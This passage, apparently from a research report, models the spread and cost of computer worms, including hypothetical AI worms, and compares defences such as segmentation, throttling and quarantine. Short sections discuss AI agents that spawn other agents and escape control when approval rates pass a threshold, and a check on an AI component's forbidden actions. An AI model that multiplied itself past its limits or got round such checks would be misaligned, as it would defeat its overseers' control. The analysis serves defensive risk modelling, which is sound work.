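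When Portugal lost all grid power, nearly 90% of users still had some mobile service after two hours, and almost two thirds had service at the worst moment. A full dependency link would have disconnected every user at once. Korkali and colleagues' Intermediate rule would also be too severe, since under it a communication node is certain to fail when its substation has shed all of its load. Grid control networks tend to have better backup than public mobile masts, so the real rule for them is probably milder still during the first few hours.

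The coupling also grew stronger during the outage. The share of users without service more than tripled between the second hour and the evening as batteries and generators ran down. The coupling also varied between companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025) reports that the Portuguese operator MEO, which had invested heavily in batteries, fared better than its rivals. A model of a long outage should therefore base the strength of its coupling on an inventory of backup power.

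The phone networks began to lose service only after the grid had collapsed, so their outages cannot have caused the collapse. Those outages matter more for recovery. According to ECO News, the expert panel recommended guaranteeing telecommunications for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, because crews restarting a grid have to coordinate.

### How long the restoration took

Published figures for the length of the Iberian blackout range from about ten hours to more than 18, partly because they measure different things. ENTSO-E (2025) reports that Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, roughly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 15 and a half hours after it. Some customers can still be without power when the transmission grid is live. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95% of demand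 by 07:00, 18 and a half hours after the collapse. Broadband Breakfast gives about ten hours for the two countries together.

None of these durations is the average customer's outage. If supply in Spain had returned at a steady rate over 16 hours, the average customer would have waited eight hours, and the undelivered energy would have been about 205 gigawatt-hours. An estimate that applies the "16 hours" reported in the press to every customer would wrongly double both figures.

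A power station usually needs electricity from the grid to start, so recovering from a total blackout requires a few stations that can start without it. Portugal had two, which started at 16:11 and 17:26 after earlier attempts at both had failed. From 18:36, a restored line from Spain sped up Portugal's recovery. As with the CrowdStrike outage, nobody had to search for an intruder, so recovery from a worm would probably take longer.

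### How often large blackouts happen

Models can also be compared with the overall record of blackouts. Studies of North American data going back to 1984, several of them by Benjamin Carreras and Ian Dobson, found that blackout sizes have a heavy tail. Very large blackouts are rare, but far more common than they would be if sizes were distributed like people's heights. Over much of the range, the number of blackouts above a given size falls roughly as a power of that size.

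Suppose a record contains 1,000 blackouts of more than 300 MW. If the number of blackouts above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, about ten should exceed 30,000 MW, close to the size of the Iberian blackout. If it is inversely proportional to size to the power of 1.5, only one should. The two curves differ much less among ordinary blackouts, which make up most of the data. In the first case, the blackouts in each tenfold range of size contribute about the same amount to the total loss, so the long-run average depends heavily on very large blackouts, which the record barely contains.

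Dobson, an electrical engineer at Iowa State University, used a branching process to estimate how cascades produce such a pattern. Each line outage causes λ further outages on average, so λ is the equivalent of the reproduction number for infections. To measure it, he split a utility's outage records into cascades separated by gaps of an hour or more, then split each cascade into generations separated by gaps of more than a minute. The number of outages in one generation divided by the number in the previous one gives λ.

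When λ is constant and below 1, a cascade that starts with one outage averages 1/(1 − λ) outages in total. The table uses the standard version of the model, in which the number of further outages follows a Poisson distribution.

| λ | Average total outages | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | No finite average | 26% | 8% |

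A modest error in λ changes the forecast for large cascades far more than the forecast for small ones, which it barely affects. Researchers can estimate λ from thousands of ordinary outages, without waiting for a catastrophe. But the method assumes that large cascades are longer versions of small ones. A voltage collapse such as the one in Iberia spreads through a different mechanism, so a value of λ estimated from routine line outages may be of little use for predicting it.

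There have been too few of the largest blackouts to check such forecasts. If Italy in 2003 and Iberia in 2025 are counted as Europe's only two blackouts of this kind in those 23 years, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from one every three years to one every 95 years. Adding Turkey's nationwide blackout of 2015 changes the interval to between one every 2.6 years and one every 37 years. Both ranges are somewhat misleading because the period begins and ends with a blackout, which makes blackouts look more frequent than they are.

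There is even less historical data on the kind of outages a worm could cause. Most cascades in the data started with one or a few outages, the situation the N-1 standard prepares a grid for. In a simple branching process, 50 simultaneous outages with a λ of 0.5 would lead to 100 in total. But 50 outages at once would use up margins that a single outage leaves intact, so λ would probably be higher, and we can't estimate by how much from historical data.

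## Joining spread and cascade in one estimate

Published work joins the steps of an estimate in two ways. Network models follow infections and failures from node to node and give the share of nodes that stop. Risk models start with the people who might release a worm and give an expected loss in money. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) identifies the central concern for a grid as how far the effects of an outside disruption can travel through interdependent systems. Network models track how far these effects travel but leave out money, while a risk model may combine these effects into a single damage figure.

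### Infection on one network, failures on another

*Infection-induced Cascading Failures* (Li and Saad, 2023) combines a worm model with a cascade model. Every node belongs to two networks. It can catch the worm in the first, such as a communication network, and fail in the second, such as a power grid.

1. In each time step, an infected node infects each susceptible neighbour with probability β, and then recovers with probability μ.
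2. A node that catches the worm also fails in the second network, and stays failed after it recovers in the first.
3. A node that never caught the worm fails too, once enough of its neighbours in the second network have failed.

Researchers usually run a model like this many times with random outcomes and average the results. Li and Saad instead calculate each node's chance of infection and failure from its neighbours' chances, leaving out any infection that a neighbour could have caught from the node itself. The method is exact for networks without loops. On a looped network of 1,600 nodes, it somewhat overestimated the outbreak compared with random simulations.

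In Li and Saad's main example, every node has five neighbours in each network and fails when three of them have failed. With a recovery probability of 0.5, a large outbreak becomes possible once the infection probability β passes 0.143. At 0.159, only 11% higher, the whole second network collapses. Li and Saad report that the worm has infected only 28.6% of the nodes by then, although their equations give 27.5% at the exact threshold.

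The table applies their equations to a very large network with five neighbours per node. The middle column is their example, and the other two change only how many failed neighbours it takes to stop a node.

| Share infected | Share failed, if two failed neighbours stop a node | If three do | If four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 21% |
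| 25% | 100% | 41% | 26% |
| 28% | 100% | 100% | 30% |

An outbreak that reaches 28% of the nodes can therefore stop everything or hardly add to the damage, depending on one assumed number. A power grid has no such fixed number, because a failed substation's effect on its neighbours depends on how much electricity they were already carrying. Li and Saad acknowledge that they left out power flow to keep the model manageable.

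Two other assumptions make the collapse more likely. The first is that every infection stops a node, although most infected English hospitals kept treating emergencies during WannaCry, and Korkali and colleagues argue that a substation normally keeps running without its control centre. The second is that nobody repairs a failed node, which is more realistic for an outbreak that lasts minutes than for one that lasts weeks. A third assumption, that failures in the second network don't affect the first, makes the collapse less likely in a long outbreak. Under this assumption, a blackout neither switches off infected computers nor stops staff from cleaning them.

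### Where protection helps in the two-layer model

Li and Saad also looked for the best nodes to protect when only a few can be protected. A protected node can't catch the worm, but it can still fail if its neighbours fail. On a small branching network of 63 nodes, three of them infected at the start, protecting five well-chosen nodes blocked the worm completely. With only four, the best plan gave up two nodes near one of the sources and saved the rest. Both plans used all the protection at the beginning.

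Li and Saad then paired a standard 118-node test grid with an artificial communication network. Choosing which nodes to protect to keep infections low worked as well as choosing them to keep failures low, and both did much better than protecting nodes at random. They then added a fragile cluster to the grid, in which one failed node was enough to bring down the next. Keeping failures low now required protecting different nodes, and a plan based only on infections did much worse. So a map of the worm's likely path is enough to choose what to protect only if no part of the grid is unusually fragile.

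### When the fault itself is the infection

*Impacts of Physical-Layer Information on Epidemic Spreading in Cyber-Physical Networked Systems* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses an epidemic model for the grid as well. A failed power station "infects" each neighbouring station with a fixed probability per step. Failed stations return to service with a fixed probability and can then fail again, as in the SIS model. Stations also send each other warnings, and a warned station takes precautions until it loses the information.

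Yuan and colleagues ran the model on a map of the US power grid with 4,941 stations and 6,594 lines. Warnings raised the infection rate needed for a large outbreak of faults and reduced the share of stations affected. They conclude that the model applies to real systems, but only the map came from one, and they did not compare the simulated faults with any recorded blackout.

Grid physics gives good reasons to doubt the result. In the invented city with three power routes, losing the north route overloads the middle one. At half the demand, the middle route would stay well below its limit and keep running. An infection model with a fixed probability gives the same risk in both cases. It also lets faults spread only to neighbours of earlier faults, whereas a real overload can cause a fault hundreds of miles away.

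The benefit of warnings also follows largely from the assumptions. In the main simulations, a warned node is completely immune, but a real operator who learns of a distant fault still has to find the right response and carry it out in time.

Borrowing from epidemiology is sometimes reasonable. Dobson's branching process, for example, uses rates measured from utility records and doesn't require each outage to be adjacent to the last one.

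### The GovAI risk model

Halstead and Righetti estimate how much yearly damage from worms would rise if AI made them much easier to write. Their model covers only human-released worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. It leaves out worms that change their own code after release, so it does not cover AI worms.

They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of a class could build such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release it if able to. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class, and the classes then combine as follows:

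chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of an attack × damage per attack

The calculation stops at the first major attack of the year, because that attack could prompt either better defences or imitators.

Halstead and Righetti split capability into two parts. The harder part is writing an "elite exploit", their term for a means of entry that works on more than ten million systems, needs no action by the victim and gives extensive control. The other part is everything else a worm needs. They made their own estimates and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Each cell below gives the medians for Halstead and Righetti, the experts and the superforecasters, in that order.

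| Attackers | Estimated number | Willing | Able to write an elite exploit | Able to do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | About 1 million | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% |
| Criminal and other organised groups | 100 to 1,000 | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% |
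| The most capable states | About 5 | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% |

With these medians, the formula gives a yearly chance of an attack of about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 38% for the experts and 26% for the forecasters. At $10 billion per attack, the expected yearly loss is $0.4 billion, $3.8 billion and $2.6 billion, respectively. Most of the gap between Halstead and Righetti and the experts comes from their estimates of how willing states are to attack. Halstead and Righetti consider states less willing because a worm can spread back to the country that released it, as NotPetya did to Russia, and because states usually gain little from indiscriminate damage outside a war.

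They then suppose that AI enables a quarter of the lone professional hackers to write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and that its developers release it for anyone to download, without safeguards. In this scenario, the model's estimate of expected damage from the first major attack rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide confidence intervals.

The scenario doesn't fit the model well. In the model, everyone in a class is equally capable, but a quarter of at least 10,000 hackers is 2,500 people or more. If only one hacker wanted to release a worm, there would be a 25% chance that this hacker could write the exploit. If ten did, there would be a 94% chance that at least one could. Halstead and Righetti write that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

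### What the survey can support

The survey's first wave, in July and August 2025, had 13 forecasters and eight experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 forecasters and only four experts, and the expert medians in the table come from those four. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts of the study.

Respondents also estimated the risk directly, without the formula. The median probability that one or more worms would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled under the AI scenario. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The study's summary describes the overall rise as three- to fivefold.

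These direct estimates are a useful check on the formula because respondents who distrust its structure can ignore it when giving them. But they are not independent evidence, since the same people had first read a 16-page version of the study without its probability estimates. The direct damage figure also covers all attacks in the year, while the formula covers only the first.

The baseline assumed no further improvement in AI, so it is now out of date. The median expert expected the AI scenario to become real in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed a dramatic improvement in writing exploits in 2026. They had not tested the model in depth, and at the time of writing no version without strong safeguards was public.

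The median respondent also thought that safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk. They disagreed widely about how much.

### Putting damage into money

The damage term is also uncertain. Halstead and Righetti estimate NotPetya's damage in two ways. The first starts from the $9.1 billion in direct and supply-chain losses that Crosignani and colleagues measured, and adds a rough allowance for Ukraine and for governments, for a total of about $17 billion. The second starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its annual output, and scales the implied cost per infection to each country's income. This gives $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti trust the first method more and settle on about $10 billion.

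WannaCry's total is even less certain. The paper's best guess, about $1 billion, comes from scaling up the English health service's losses. Applying NotPetya's cost per infection gives an upper figure of about $4 billion. Another way of scaling the health service's losses, given in a footnote, would put the total anywhere from $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

For worst-case versions of the two worms, released in 2017, they compare four methods.

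| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to over $3 trillion | Ignores defenders and the shrinking pool of hosts |
| Apply NotPetya's claimed cost to Ukraine to the whole world | $408 billion | Rests on one claim that nobody can verify |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion | Leaves out all other costs |
| Use scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion | Does not explain some key inputs |

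The third figure contains an arithmetic error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion. The correction doesn't affect the overall conclusion of about $100 billion, which is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Halstead and Righetti caution that the same worms might do less damage today because security has improved.

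Damage probably does not rise in proportion to infections. A company may have to stop work once 10% of its computers are infected, so infecting the other 90% would add much less damage. Cleaning 100 million machines may also cost less than 100 times as much as cleaning one million, because technicians can reuse their methods.

### How far the damage figure counts knock-on failures

Halstead and Righetti include losses to suppliers and customers that the worm never infected. But their model excludes physical damage and has no term for how strongly one infrastructure depends on another. It therefore accounts for knock-on failures only to the extent that they occurred in 2017, when neither worm caused a large blackout. If a future worm stopped a power grid, the loss could be far outside the range that the model draws on.

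The Lloyd's scenarios treat indirect losses as a separate step. They describe a worm that arrives by email, spreads through a company's network, encrypts its files and forwards itself to the company's contacts. Lloyd's estimated the number of infected companies from each sector's size and defences, and then the share of computers infected in each. It added up clean-up costs, lost revenue and ransoms, then applied a multiplier based on trade between industries to account for indirect losses.

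The mildest scenario has 250,000 infected companies and about 30 million encrypted computers. Direct losses are $59 billion and indirect losses $26 billion, for a total of $85 billion. The most severe scenario adds a payload that deletes backups, which raises total losses to $193 billion.

Indirect losses are about 45% of direct losses in all three scenarios, but were about four times direct losses in Crosignani and colleagues' study of NotPetya. Some of the difference may come from the companies involved, since the study began with eight large firms, including a global shipping line, while Lloyd's averaged over whole sectors. Both ratios measure losses passed on through trade, so neither can replace a model of how failures spread from one infrastructure to another.

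### Errors in combining the factors

The product of the factors' medians is easily mistaken for an expected loss. The invented region of 10,000 hosts described earlier had a loss of $54 million, assuming that 2% of infections stop a service and that outages last 12 hours. Suppose instead that the share of infections that stop a service is equally likely to be 0.2%, 2% or 20%, and that outages are equally likely to last 1.2, 12 or 120 hours. The medians are unchanged, but the average loss is much higher.

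| How the two factors combine | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Multiply the medians | $54 million |
| Vary both, independently | $739 million |
| Vary both, high values together | $1.8 billion |
| Vary both, high values of one with low values of the other | $54 million |

The median loss is $54 million in every row, which is a fair estimate of what a typical outbreak would cost. It is the wrong figure for setting an insurance premium or a protection budget, because a few very costly outcomes account for most of the average.

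Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use Monte Carlo simulation instead of multiplying medians. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its likely range, calculates the resulting loss and repeats this many times. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. The nine experts they consulted disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The procedure in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), begins by fitting a range of values to each expert's uncertainty, so the result still depends on the experts.

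The last two rows of the table show the effect of treating linked factors as independent. A worm that stops many services probably also takes longer to clear up, because the same technicians have to repair everything, which raises the average loss. The same problem affects the GovAI scenario. Multiplying the 25% of lone hackers who could write an elite exploit by Halstead and Righetti's 8% chance of completing the other tasks gives 2%. They note that an AI good at writing exploits would probably be good at the other tasks too, which could bring the combined figure much closer to 25%. Random sampling doesn't correct this unless the analyst builds the link into the model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cautions that the assumed pattern of causes is hard to validate.

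Indirect losses are easy to count twice because many published damage figures already include them. NotPetya's $9.1 billion total is about five times its direct losses of $1.8 billion. Multiplying the total by five again for knock-on effects would wrongly give $46 billion. In Li and Saad's model, the failed nodes include the infected ones, so with 20% of nodes infected and 27% failed, the cascade added 7 percentage points.

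When the cascade model has a threshold, treating a worm's laboratory reach as its field reach can determine the result. Entering the 62% reach of Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm into Li and Saad's example gives total collapse. If only a tenth of hosts had a usable flaw, the expected reach would be about 6%, and the cascade would add almost nothing.

Ignoring the response usually makes an estimate too high. Halstead and Righetti expect that a worst-case WannaCry would have slowed substantially after infecting a third to a half of the vulnerable computers, giving people more time to patch or disconnect the rest. An attacker could reduce that advantage by delaying the payload until the worm has spread widely. The response can also add to the disruption, as when Colonial shut its pipeline as a precaution. An estimate therefore needs to account for both the infections a response prevents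 and the services it interrupts.

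## Network changes that limit the spread of software

An outbreak keeps growing only while each infected host infects more than one other on average. Defenders can prevent this growth by reducing how many hosts a worm can contact, how many of those hosts are vulnerable, how fast the worm tries to infect them, or how long each infected host stays connected.

| Change | Quantity it alters | Main cost | Usual way of failing |
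|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Contacts per host, largest eigenvalue | Finding every connection that people's work depends on | A connection nobody recorded |
| Removing single links | Contacts per host, largest eigenvalue | Lost functions | Links that exist only some of the time |
| Protecting hubs | Largest eigenvalue | A map of the network | Too many hosts have many links |
| Acquaintance immunisation | Largest eigenvalue | Checking the contacts of many hosts | Same as for hubs |
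| Limits on connection rates | Speed | Delays for busy programs | The worm is already slow |
| Blocking and filtering during an outbreak | Time available to spread | Loss of legitimate traffic | Late detection, unfiltered paths |
| Mixing software | Vulnerable share | Several systems to maintain | The worm can enter several kinds |

### One open network against ten segments

Segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only chosen connections between them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, distinguishes large segments, such as a whole data centre, from microsegments, in which a server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its job. Segments can be very small in a control system. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with seven partner agencies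 in January 2026, gives the example of a sensor that may communicate only with its own controller.

Dividing a network into closed segments limits how many hosts a worm can infect. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 hosts, a worm has an R0 of 2 and repaired hosts are immune. If every host can contact every other, a worm that takes hold infects about 80% of them, or 800. If the hosts are instead divided into ten closed segments of 100, and each infected host makes as many attempts as before but only within its own segment, R0 within the segment is still 2 and the worm infects about 80 hosts.

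Real segments need some connections between them. Suppose one attempt in 400 crosses to another segment. The 80 infected hosts make about 160 attempts that would infect a susceptible host, so they cause 0.4 infections elsewhere on average. Half of these infections die out by chance, which leaves 0.2 further outbreaks per affected segment. Those outbreaks can start others, so the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 outbreaks, or 100 infected hosts.

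| Layout | Expected number of infected hosts |
|---|---|
| One open network | 800 |
| Ten closed segments | 80 |
| Ten segments with few crossings | 100 |
| Few crossings, plus a forgotten connection to one other segment | 150 |
| Few crossings, plus a forgotten server that can reach every segment | 480 |

In the last two rows, the worm uses the forgotten connection to infect one host in the other segment, or one in each of the other nine, and half of these infections die out. The connection to a single segment raises the expected reach by half, while the connection to a shared server raises it almost fivefold. An audit should therefore probably start with machines that manage, update or back up many others.

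A low rate of crossings between segments can also be enough for the worm to spread through the whole network. Once one attempt in 80 gets across, each affected segment starts one further outbreak on average. *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases* describes a similar pattern for local networks behind strong firewalls, which are hard for a worm to enter but let it spread rapidly once inside.

These figures are for a worm that tries only hosts it can reach. If a worm instead picked among all 1,000 addresses at random, much as Code Red did on the internet, the segment boundaries would block nine tenths of its attempts. Its R0 would fall from 2 to 0.2, and it would infect 1.25 hosts on average instead of 80. Evidence that segmentation stopped an older worm may therefore overstate how well it protects against an agent that first looks for hosts it can reach.

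The largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which sets the epidemic threshold, falls from 999 to 99 when the open network is divided into ten closed segments. Forgotten connections raise it only slightly, to 99.01 for a single link between two segments and to about 108 for a server linked to all 1,000 hosts. Designs with similar eigenvalues can still differ between 80 infected hosts and several hundred, so eigenvalues alone are not enough to compare them.

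### How well segmentation holds in practice

The main work in segmentation is finding out which connections an organisation uses. CISA recommends segmenting one application or group of machines at a time. Staff list everything the group depends on, choose the rules, and then run them in a mode that reports violations without blocking anything. The reports show which connections the list left out before blocking one interrupts somebody's work.

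Rules that block all traffic not explicitly allowed also block forgotten connections, but only those that pass through the equipment enforcing the rules. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a control network, which may be missing from the network diagram. It advises operators to identify every data flow, and treats filtering by address and traffic type as the minimum between zones.

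Control equipment is harder to divide into small network segments than office equipment. CISA warns that software that enforces segmentation rules on each device may not work on industrial or older machines. Firewalls and routers then have to enforce the rules instead. NCSC accepts segmentation as a way to manage the risk from obsolete devices, but only temporarily, while the operator plans their replacement.

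Tests by CISA suggest that network boundaries are often weaker than their designs imply. In one test, a CISA "red team", specialists who imitate attackers, moved between several distant sites of a large infrastructure organisation with mature security (CISA, 2023). CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a later test with a similar outcome. HSToday reports that weak segmentation let the team move through the organisation in the later test, and that the organisation had relied too heavily on software that detects attacks on individual machines.

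CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard searched one infrastructure operator's network for intruders and published the weaknesses they found. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. CISA, Coast Guard Issue Wake-Up Call for Critical Infrastructure*, ordinary office accounts could directly reach the part of the network that held the control system.

Three organisations are too few to estimate how often segmentation fails, and a published advisory is more likely when there is something to correct. The two tests also used skilled people rather than a worm. But all three cases concern infrastructure operators, and they are enough reason not to assume that a segmentation plan will have its full effect. For the invented network, an estimate should give both 100 and 480 infected hosts unless somebody has tested the boundaries.

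### Links that exist only some of the time

Most plans for cutting links start from a map of the network at one moment. To find out how much such a map misses when the links change, *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) compares the number of links between two halves of a network at one instant with the number that exist at some point during a period. Someone who wants to keep the halves apart permanently, without knowing when each link will exist, has to block every link in the second count.

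Takashita simulated an artificial network of 16,384 nodes in which each node has one working link at a time and the links change in a cycle of 14 steps. No link joins the two halves of the network at 13 of the steps, but 8,192 links do at the other step, and a spreading agent can reach nearly every node in 14 steps. Adding a permanent ring of links makes a snapshot of a single step more misleading, because an observer usually sees two links between the halves and may think that blocking them is enough to stop the agent from crossing.

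A defender's chance of seeing the links that matter grows only in proportion to the time spent watching, so watching half the cycle gives about a 50% chance. A defender who knows the timetable exactly can block each link only when it is live. This requires an average of 585 blocks at a time, and a timing error of one step removes all protection.

This network is an extreme case. Takashita also measured links between the large networks that make up the internet, using records from 1997 to 2000 and from 2024 to 2026. Excluding growth, the total number of links that existed at any point over two years was only 1.5 to 2 times the number in a typical snapshot. A map of a network like the internet is therefore roughly right. Takashita acknowledges that company networks may change faster.

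NCSC recommends enabling maintenance connections to control systems only when somebody needs them. This reduces exposure, but it protects less well against slow worms that remain undetected. If a supplier's link is open for one hour a week, an inspection at a random moment has a 1 in 168 chance of finding it open. A worm that staff remove from a host after three hours would have about a 2% chance of being there while the link is open. One that stays for ten days would always be there for at least one of the weekly connections.

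In another part of the study, Takashita applied the same principle to software. A trading program had an AI component that was not supposed to place orders. The existing safety check searched one file for forbidden names, using an outdated list. The new check traced every function that the component could reach. When Takashita planted eight faults, the old check caught two and the new one caught all eight.

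The evidence for the new check is limited. On a second program, it first reported three dangerous entry points when there were 11, because it did not recognise some features of that program's code. Takashita built or wrote all the software in these tests and planted the faults, and notes that nobody else has yet tried to break the argument. The study supports checking what a program can reach, but the score of eight out of eight does not predict how often the check would succeed on other software.

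### Protecting the best-connected hosts

Immunising a host means making it impossible to infect. In a star network with one hub and 100 leaves, immunising the hub stops a worm from passing between leaves, while immunising ten random leaves barely helps. On heavy-tailed networks, immunising random hosts does little until nearly all of them are immune. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* compares antivirus software to random immunisation, because each user decides whether to install and update it. The software protects the individual user but does not eradicate the virus.

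Finding the hubs normally requires a map of the network, but *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed a method that works without one.

1. Pick a host at random.
2. Pick one of its contacts at random.
3. Immunise the contact, and repeat.

If we pick a host at random and then pick one of its contacts at random, a host with ten links is ten times as likely to be the contact as a host with one link. In a star network with one hub and 100 other hosts, this method finds the hub 100 times in 101, compared with once in 101 when picking a host directly. Cohen and colleagues calculated that protecting the contacts chosen this way, called "acquaintance immunisation", could stop an epidemic on typical heavy-tailed networks by protecting about 25% of the nodes, whereas random protection needed almost 100%.

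The 25% figure understates the work involved, because many of the hosts picked are already immune. In one of the networks Cohen and colleagues studied, the number of picks had to equal 81% of the number of nodes. The 25% figure also applies to networks in which some nodes have only one link. Cohen and colleagues found much higher thresholds when every node had at least four links.

Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007), in *Improving immunization strategies*, put the requirement at 20% to 25%, lower than for random protection but higher than for targeted protection. They proposed another method that also uses only local information and performed almost as well as targeted protection on three social networks and an artificial one. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, explains that protection works better the more the defender knows about the whole network, but that this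 knowledge is often incomplete in practice.

All of these methods depend on hubs that have far more connections than other nodes. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) measured four networks through which malicious software can spread.

| Network | Pattern of links | Hosts or users to protect, best-connected first |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses that can contact each other | All have about the same number | Not effective |
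| Computers with a shared administrator account | Four distinct groups | Not effective |
| Email address books | Moderately uneven | About 10% |
| Email exchanged over four months | Moderately uneven | About 87% |

The last two networks both concern email, yet the share that must be protected still differs almost ninefold. Which network matters depends on how a worm finds new hosts, so a list of hubs drawn up for one worm may be wrong for the next. Balthrop and colleagues considered even 10% too many to protect. That seems too pessimistic for a company that manages all its machines centrally, but a software update protects a host only against attacks on the flaws it fixes.

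Hubs may also matter when AI agents influence one another without infection. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had all settled on one of two words. They replaced some with "committed" agents that always used the other word, and looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the consensus in at least half of the runs. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the least connected nodes.

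These agents followed word-choice probabilities that earlier research had extracted from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, instead of querying a language model during the simulation. They remembered only their last five interactions. The results varied widely between models. Adopting a word also takes repeated encounters, whereas a single successful attempt can infect a host, so the percentages can't serve as inputs to an epidemic model.

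Removing links can slow a worm, but the study suggests that with some models it can also make a population of agents easier to sway. For Phi-4, one of the four models tested, randomly placed committed agents had to make up 26% to 29% of a fully connected population to sway it, but only 10% to 13% of one in which each agent had four neighbours. Llama showed the opposite pattern in one of its two sets of tests.

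### Limits on connection rates

A connection-rate limit, or "throttle", restricts how many new machines a computer can contact per second. Balthrop and colleagues favour it because it doesn't depend on the shape of the network. The 2001 worm Nimda tried about 400 new machines per second, while ordinary computers contacted at most about one new web server per second. A limit of one per second would have little effect on normal work but would slow Nimda 400-fold, so a day's spread would take more than a year.

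The benefit depends on the worm's speed without the limit. The table applies that limit to other worms, using the attempt rates and recalculated doubling times given earlier.

| Worm | New hosts tried | Doubling time | Doubling time with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 4,000 per second | 6 seconds | 7 hours |
| Code Red | 11 per second | 26 minutes | 5 hours |
| AI worm (assumed) | One per hour | 3 days | 3 days |

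The limit would have slowed Slammer's spread from minutes to several days, giving people enough time to act. It would hardly affect the AI worms tested so far, and a limit strict enough to slow them would also stop most legitimate work.

Throttling also needs wide adoption. If half the vulnerable hosts lacked the limit, they would spread the worm at full speed, and the number of infected hosts would take only twice as long to double. Even with full adoption, that number grows exponentially, so somebody has to use the extra time to remove the worm.

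Takashita considers a related limit for AI agents that can start other agents. Suppose each agent makes eight requests to start another, and the system approves a fixed share of them at random. If it approves one in ten, each agent starts 0.8 others on average and the population dies out. If it approves slightly more than one in eight, the average is 1.1, and about a fifth of the simulated populations escaped control. In this example the refusals keep the average below one, although Takashita concludes that they are unnecessary below that threshold. A fixed cap on the total number of agents is more dependable because it works at any approval rate.

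### Reaction times in *Internet Quarantine*

The measures described so far are in place before an outbreak. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) studied how quickly an automatic system would have to respond to an outbreak already under way. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and ten infection attempts per second from each infected host, and compared two responses. Address blocking makes all other hosts ignore an infected host once the system has detected it. Content filtering recognises the worm's data and blocks it from any sender.

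To keep the worm to 1% of vulnerable hosts for 24 hours, address blocking had to react within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours. These times are based on the worst 5% of at least 100 simulated outbreaks rather than the average, because a worm that happens to spread quickly early on gets much further.

An infected host that tries ten of the 4.3 billion addresses per second takes about 20 minutes on average to find a vulnerable one. If the system blocks each infected host sooner than that, each infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. The same condition, R0 below 1, applies to a worm of any speed. Content filtering can act later because a single detection protects every host, so the worm can spread freely before that detection without causing a large outbreak.

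Faster worms leave very little time to respond. For a worm making 100 attempts per second, Moore and colleagues found that address blocking had to react within three minutes to limit the worm to 10% of hosts, and content filtering within 18 minutes. The paper later gives 1% for the same 18 minutes, but 10% fits the worm's growth rate better. At 1,000 attempts per second, content filtering had to react within about two minutes.

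These simulations assumed that every host took part. Moore and colleagues then placed the filters on a map of the internet from July 2001, with a reaction time of two hours.

| Where the filters were | Result after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | More than 25% of vulnerable hosts infected |
| The 20 best-connected networks | A minority infected |
| The 40 best-connected networks | Less than 5% infected |

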